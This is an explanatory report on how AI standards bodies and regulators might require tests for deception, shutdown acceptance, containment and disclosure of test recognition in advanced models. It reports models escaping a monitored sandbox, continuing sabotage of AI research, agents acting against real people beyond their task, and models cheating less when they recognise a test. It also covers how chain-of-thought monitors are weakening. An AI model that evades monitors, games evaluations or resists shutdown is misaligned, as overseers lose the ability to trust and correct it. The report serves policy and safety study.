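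Bisconti and Galisai also answer the objection that AI is too unpredictable for reproducible tests. Many systems give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories will seldom get identical results. They would instead require the measured property to stay stable. A laboratory would first fix the software version and the sources of randomness, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changed.

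Suppose a hospital standard allowed a system to miss 15% of sick people, and System A missed 10 of 100, or 10%. With only 100 sick people in the test, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If it missed 100 of 1,000, the interval would narrow to between 8.3% and 12%. The standard would have to specify whether the measured rate or the top of the interval must be below 15%. System A passes the smaller test under the first rule but fails it under the second, while System B fails under both. The second rule protects patients better but requires developers to find more test cases. Once the committee has chosen a rule, any competent laboratory can apply it.

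Bisconti and Galisai argue for their scheme but did not try it on a real product. They point out that parts of it are ordinary practice in other safety engineering, and the example suggests that the measurements are feasible. A general standard could at least prevent a provider from reporting 90% accuracy without revealing which mistakes its system makes. That would help buyers and regulators even if nobody agreed on *U*.

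Someone would still have to set the limits for each sector. Medicine has regulators and specialists with long experience of weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms, but employers and job applicants have no similar tradition of agreeing on an acceptable gap in CV software. A committee that set one would be deciding how much unfairness applicants must tolerate. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman urged openness about participants, which would matter more for such a committee than for a test method that any laboratory can repeat.

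## Requirements on how advanced AI behaves

The most advanced AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and then behave differently. Their developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did in tests, whereas a hospital that tests diagnostic software on 1,000 patients can usually assume that it will treat the next patient in the same way. Many of these models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and that "Alignment is not solved".

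Four requirements would deal with different parts of the problem:

- tests for deception, in which the developer checks whether a model misleads people, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities;
- acceptance of shutdown, meaning that a model stops when an authorised person tells it to and does not try to get around the order;
- containment during testing, which keeps an agent from reaching people and systems outside the test;
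- disclosure of suspected testing, under which the developer reports when a model's written reasoning suggests that it has recognised a test.

### What the existing texts contain

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, has worked more on shutdown than on other AI behavior. In April 2024, ISO/IEC (2024) published TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of AI systems. It covers whether an operator can observe the system's state, the process and cost of transferring control from the system to a person, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. According to its scope, the committee's guidance on human oversight, which reached its final ballot in 2026, extends this specification. Neither document's scope mentions a system that tries to keep control. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which could eventually include tests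 for deception.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. JTC 21, the European committee, is writing a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that should explain how. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) compares the Act with JTC 21's drafts as of January 2026. Most were confidential, so the paper describes them only by scope. The draft on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and the one on cybersecurity covers the dangers of letting an agent use outside tools.

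These standards apply only to high-risk uses, so they leave out many agents. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk under the AI Act, but one that writes and deploys code is normally subject only to lighter duties. Even an excellent European standard on shutdown would therefore not automatically cover the coding agent, which may have much more access to other computers than the CV screener.

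A footnote in the paper calls a system that changes its own goals without outside control "the domain of science fiction". The remark is there to distinguish such a system from ordinary full automation, so it would be unfair to read much into it. But a committee that accepted the description would have a reason to leave the subject out of its standards without looking at any evidence. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. These agents may not have changed their goals, but a requirement on behaviour would have to cover what they did.

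ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, treats AI mainly as a security problem. In its baseline standard, EN 304 223, it tells developers to build systems in separate development environments, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. These measures help with containment, but the standard is mostly about attackers who tamper with or misuse a system. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations in its voluntary AI risk management framework to have a way of deactivating systems whose results depart from their intended use.

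The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to meeting all four requirements. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter is for companies with the most capable models, which the Act generally identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control, which the code defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Their testing methods must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code also treats models as possible insider threats and calls for sandboxes, or isolated environments, around them.

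| | Tests for deception | Acceptance of shutdown | Containment during testing | Disclosure of suspected testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | General work on red teaming | Framework for transferring control | No specific text | No specific text |
| JTC 21 | Outside the drafts' public scope | Draft on human oversight | Draft on cybersecurity, for finished products | Outside the drafts' public scope |
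| ETSI | Security testing | Human oversight | Separate development environments | No specific text |
| NIST | General advice on testing | Advice on deactivation | General advice on security | No specific text |
| EU code | Methods must limit deception | Assessment of loss of control | Sandboxes around models | No separate duty |

The entries on shutdown are weaker than they look, because most of these texts cover only whether the operator has a way to stop the system. Whether a system accepts shutdown also depends on how the model responds to the order. A company could meet the first requirement by installing a stop button, even if its agent had learned that it scores better by finishing the task first. Nannini and colleagues list this danger, the evasion of oversight, among the risks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results.

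### What "measurement science" includes

In August 2024, the researcher Keegan McBride argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, published by the American think tank CNAS, that work on AI safety could damage NIST. He argued that NIST helps American standards spread abroad because people regard it as politically neutral, a reputation it earned by concentrating on "measurement science" and keeping politics out of its work. New proposals would have NIST evaluate AI systems itself for safety, alongside an "increasingly politicized" US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up inside the agency. In McBride's view, this would involve NIST in political decisions, and other countries might stop trusting its work.

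The concern about trust is reasonable. NIST cannot force anyone to use its documents, so its influence depends on its reputation, as ISO's does. McBride had no evident commercial stake, though the argument would suit any company that did not want the government to test its models.

But NIST had been testing commercial software for decades. It runs face recognition programs from many companies on the same images and publishes the error rates. In 2019 it reported that many of the programs produced more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others, a measurement that was also politically charged. NIST set no pass mark for the programs, which supports distinguishing measurement from regulation but not keeping the agency out of evaluation. NIST had also adopted Dual EC, a random number generator in which the NSA could have hidden a back door, so its record of keeping politics out of science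 was less clean than the argument assumes.

Measurement involves choices too, as one of AISI's tests illustrates. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Even so, the model refused to try in 64% of all runs, which the 45% leaves out. As a share of every run, it escaped unnoticed in

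0.36 × 0.45 = 0.162, or about 16%.

The 45% figure is a better guide to what the model can do, and the 16% figure to how often it did it in this test. Both are correct, and a safety official would want both, but a developer selling a product would probably prefer to quote the 16%.

The claim to neutrality in "measurement science" is therefore true of only part of the work. NIST can measure either percentage without favouring anyone, but somebody has to decide which one a requirement should use and how high it may be. McBride was right that those decisions could make enemies for the agency. If NIST avoids these decisions, the companies or another body will have to make them.

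### Institutes without "safety" in their names

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. The international network of such institutes has also dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

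The American centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers. Its new instructions were to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that the government considered burdensome. The British government said its institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

Britain's AISI continued to research how models behave after its name changed. It has since tested whether models would sabotage AI research, a subject clearly connected to alignment. In tests of several Anthropic models, AISI found none that started sabotage unprompted. When given sabotage attempts already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued them in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI cautioned that its techniques were still in development.

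The new wording may even have protected this research, since "security" and "measurement" are easier to defend before a government that associates "AI safety" with regulation. Nobody can be sure, because there is no case of the same government keeping the old name to compare with. The loss is clearer, since people who face discrimination by AI can no longer expect the British institute to study it, even though an error rate that differs between ethnic groups is as measurable as an escape from a sandbox.

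A focus on national security may also narrow the study of models' own behaviour, because it covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a power station more easily than a model that misleads its developer. Deception fits especially poorly if officials want a demonstrable risk before they act, since successful deception is hard to demonstrate.

The international network's name relies on the same sort of appeal as McBride's argument. Governments that disagree about regulating AI can all support better measurement, which probably makes cooperation easier. Agreeing on how to test a model does not commit them to act on a bad result.

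### What the Oxford interviews found

Delegates can also oppose a requirement by arguing that the science is too immature. The fullest support for this objection comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people from competing organisations. They chose this mix because standards writers have an interest in more standards, and one interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail" for ISO to hammer.

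The interviewees thought international standards could play some role, and praised the standards bodies' reputation and procedures. They also described four difficulties. Few companies had a reason to adopt the standards. Civil society, small firms and poorer countries struggled to take part. The bodies had little experience with questions about values. The technology was also changing faster than committees could work, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months.

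According to the study, disagreements in these bodies have to be "laid out on technical grounds". Many interviewees doubted that this approach suited questions of fairness, and one observed that committees preferred to decide what counted as a proper procedure. An ISO and IEC report, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. That makes the subject easier for engineers to discuss, but an accurate system can still reproduce an unfair situation.

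Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should write management and procedural standards for "trailing-edge" issues, on which good practice is well established. They say newer organisations, such as the government AI institutes and industry groups, should write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, and the traditional bodies should work with them as partners. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, already had a formal link to the ISO and IEC committees, but they found that links with the government institutes appeared weak.

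The division is sensible, but its evidence comes from a study of fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that their case may not represent other subjects. The four requirements fall on both sides of the division. Much of shutdown and containment is trailing-edge, because engineers have long experience of emergency stops and of isolating dangerous software. Deception tests and disclosure of suspected testing are newer.

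The division also affects who decides. According to the study, the newer organisations work more closely with AI companies, and industry groups do not have to give each country a vote. A company that wanted to influence how others test its models for deception would therefore have good reason to describe the subject as leading-edge, and that description would often be accurate.

### When a model recognises a test

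AISI's December 2026 report contains the best evidence that tests for deception are immature. Companies commonly monitor an AI agent by having another model read its actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the agent before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the report, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

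One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

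In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do change it is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and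 telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI, which benefits from the finding that models behave better with customers than in tests. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data on real use to check this finding.

Safety researchers fear that models will behave better when they know they are being tested, and a smaller experiment found this effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The post reports a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

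The two rates are still useful for showing what this behaviour would do to a standard. Suppose that a standard allows a model to cheat in no more than 10% of test runs, and that a model cheats 34% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 7% of the time when it does. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises, the laboratory will measure

cheating rate = 0.34(1 − *a*) + 0.07*a*.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured cheating rate | Result |
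|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | fails |
| 50% | 20.5% | fails |
| 90% | 9.7% | passes |

The model passes once it recognises about 89% of the tests, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Two laboratories using the same test would both measure about 9.7%, so the result would be repeatable but misleading. If the model could recognise the test from one laboratory's wording but not from the other's, they would measure 7% and 34% respectively. Under the Commission's checklist for European standards, tests should be repeatable, which would expose a disagreement between laboratories but not a misleading result that both obtain.

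Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, also warns that a model that can both recognise tests and deceive people may appear harmless until its release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. If so, when a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

This makes it attractive to have developers disclose how often a model suspects it is being tested, but even that needs a rule for counting. Automated testers sometimes rewind a conversation and try a different continuation when a model mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose this happens in 40 of 100 conversations, and the model mentions a test again after the rewind in 10 of them. Counting only the final versions gives 10%. Counting every conversation in which the model mentioned a test at any point gives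 40%. Counting each of the other 30 rewound conversations as half, because the model mentioned a test in one of two versions, gives 25%. A developer could honestly disclose any of the three. It could also train its model not to mention tests, which would lower all three figures without making the model less aware of being tested.

### An objection that can be true and convenient

The objection about immaturity is therefore sound against a fixed test for deception with a pass mark. The result might not predict how the model behaves in use, and new models might behave differently before a committee had finished its draft. For example, peralice published a post on how often models keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test, and Fable 5.2, which came out four days later, did the opposite.

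The objection that tests for deception are too unreliable to support a requirement is also convenient for developers, who face no requirement while it stands. But if the tests are that unreliable, they can't support a company's assurance that its model is safe to release either. A delegate who accepts both conclusions is probably worried about the science, while one who accepts only the first resembles the telephone carriers of 1976, who rejected datagrams as untested and then approved a text of their own that was a few hours old.

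Developers also have some control over how long the immaturity lasts. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from international standards work. The study gives innocent reasons for this: the companies have no tradition of taking part, and their products work without common standards. But a committee without the people who know the models best will take longer to write a good test, and the delay then becomes an argument for leaving the work to the companies.

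The objection also doesn't apply equally to all four requirements. After the August incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made in about two months: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their surroundings. A standard could require all three before anyone knows how to detect deception. It would have to cover outside testers as well as developers, because the agents in this incident were part of a government institute's test.

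Containment has limits. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Cutting that access makes a test safer but less realistic, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as a test. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that nobody can contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models' capabilities. These are good reasons to revise a containment standard often, but they hardly justify having no standard.

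### Four routes to a requirement

A process duty tells a company what to do and record without fixing the result. It might require a developer to test for deception, report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and explain how this affected its conclusions. Such a duty can remain usable across several generations of models, and auditors already know how to check procedures. Standards committees also agree on this kind of text most easily. As with accuracy under the AI Act, however, a company can follow every step and still choose a lenient limit. For example, a developer could comply by recording that its model had recognised 90% of the tests and calling the remaining risk acceptable.

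Standards for test methods would let outsiders compare models and make it harder for developers to choose the most flattering figure. But a published test is easy to train for and may be easy to recognise. A standard could partly address this by specifying how to build a test while keeping the tasks secret. It could also require laboratories to run each task with and without a line revealing that it is a test, and to report both rates. A gap as large as the one between 34% and 7% would then be a finding in itself.

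Testing of this kind needs more access than outsiders usually have. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that examining only the final version of a model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo Research is trying to become such an evaluator, so it would gain business from this. Its argument still fits the OpenAI study, in which only the company could compare tests with real use. But evaluators who work in a company's offices for months may find it harder to stay independent, and a standard would have to address that too.

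A code that accompanies a law can go into more detail than a standard that needs the agreement of national bodies from dozens of countries, which is probably one reason the EU code mentions deception by models and the published standards do not. The code also has some legal weight, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and companies can use the code to show that they comply. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both remain subject to the Act.

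The code may also be temporary. Under the Act, companies can rely on it until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is available. If the Commission requests one, delegations will be able to reopen every sentence on loss of control, and any delegation could argue that a clause on deception is too immature for a standard. Clauses included in the standard would gain the presumption of conformity that the code lacks.

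The United States has taken the fastest route. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the White House published a set of dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

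| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

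The word "safety" has returned to American policy about 18 months after the government removed it from the name of its institute. If the six companies keep to the timetable, they will have their minimum standards four months after signing, while ISO's shortest schedule takes a year and a half. Several of the six are among the companies whose models most need such tests.

The accord gains speed but lacks most of what makes a standard useful to outsiders. It is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the commitments that have dates mentions deception, shutdown, containment or an AI's ability to recognize when it is being tested. The phrase "technical safety controls" could cover all four or none of them, and it doesn't indicate who will decide.

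The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a rule that only accredited firms qualify, but the question is still a good one. The companies could require their auditors to meet the ISO and IEC standard for firms that certify AI management systems. But auditors also need criteria to check a company against, and for now those will be the minimum standards each company has written for itself.
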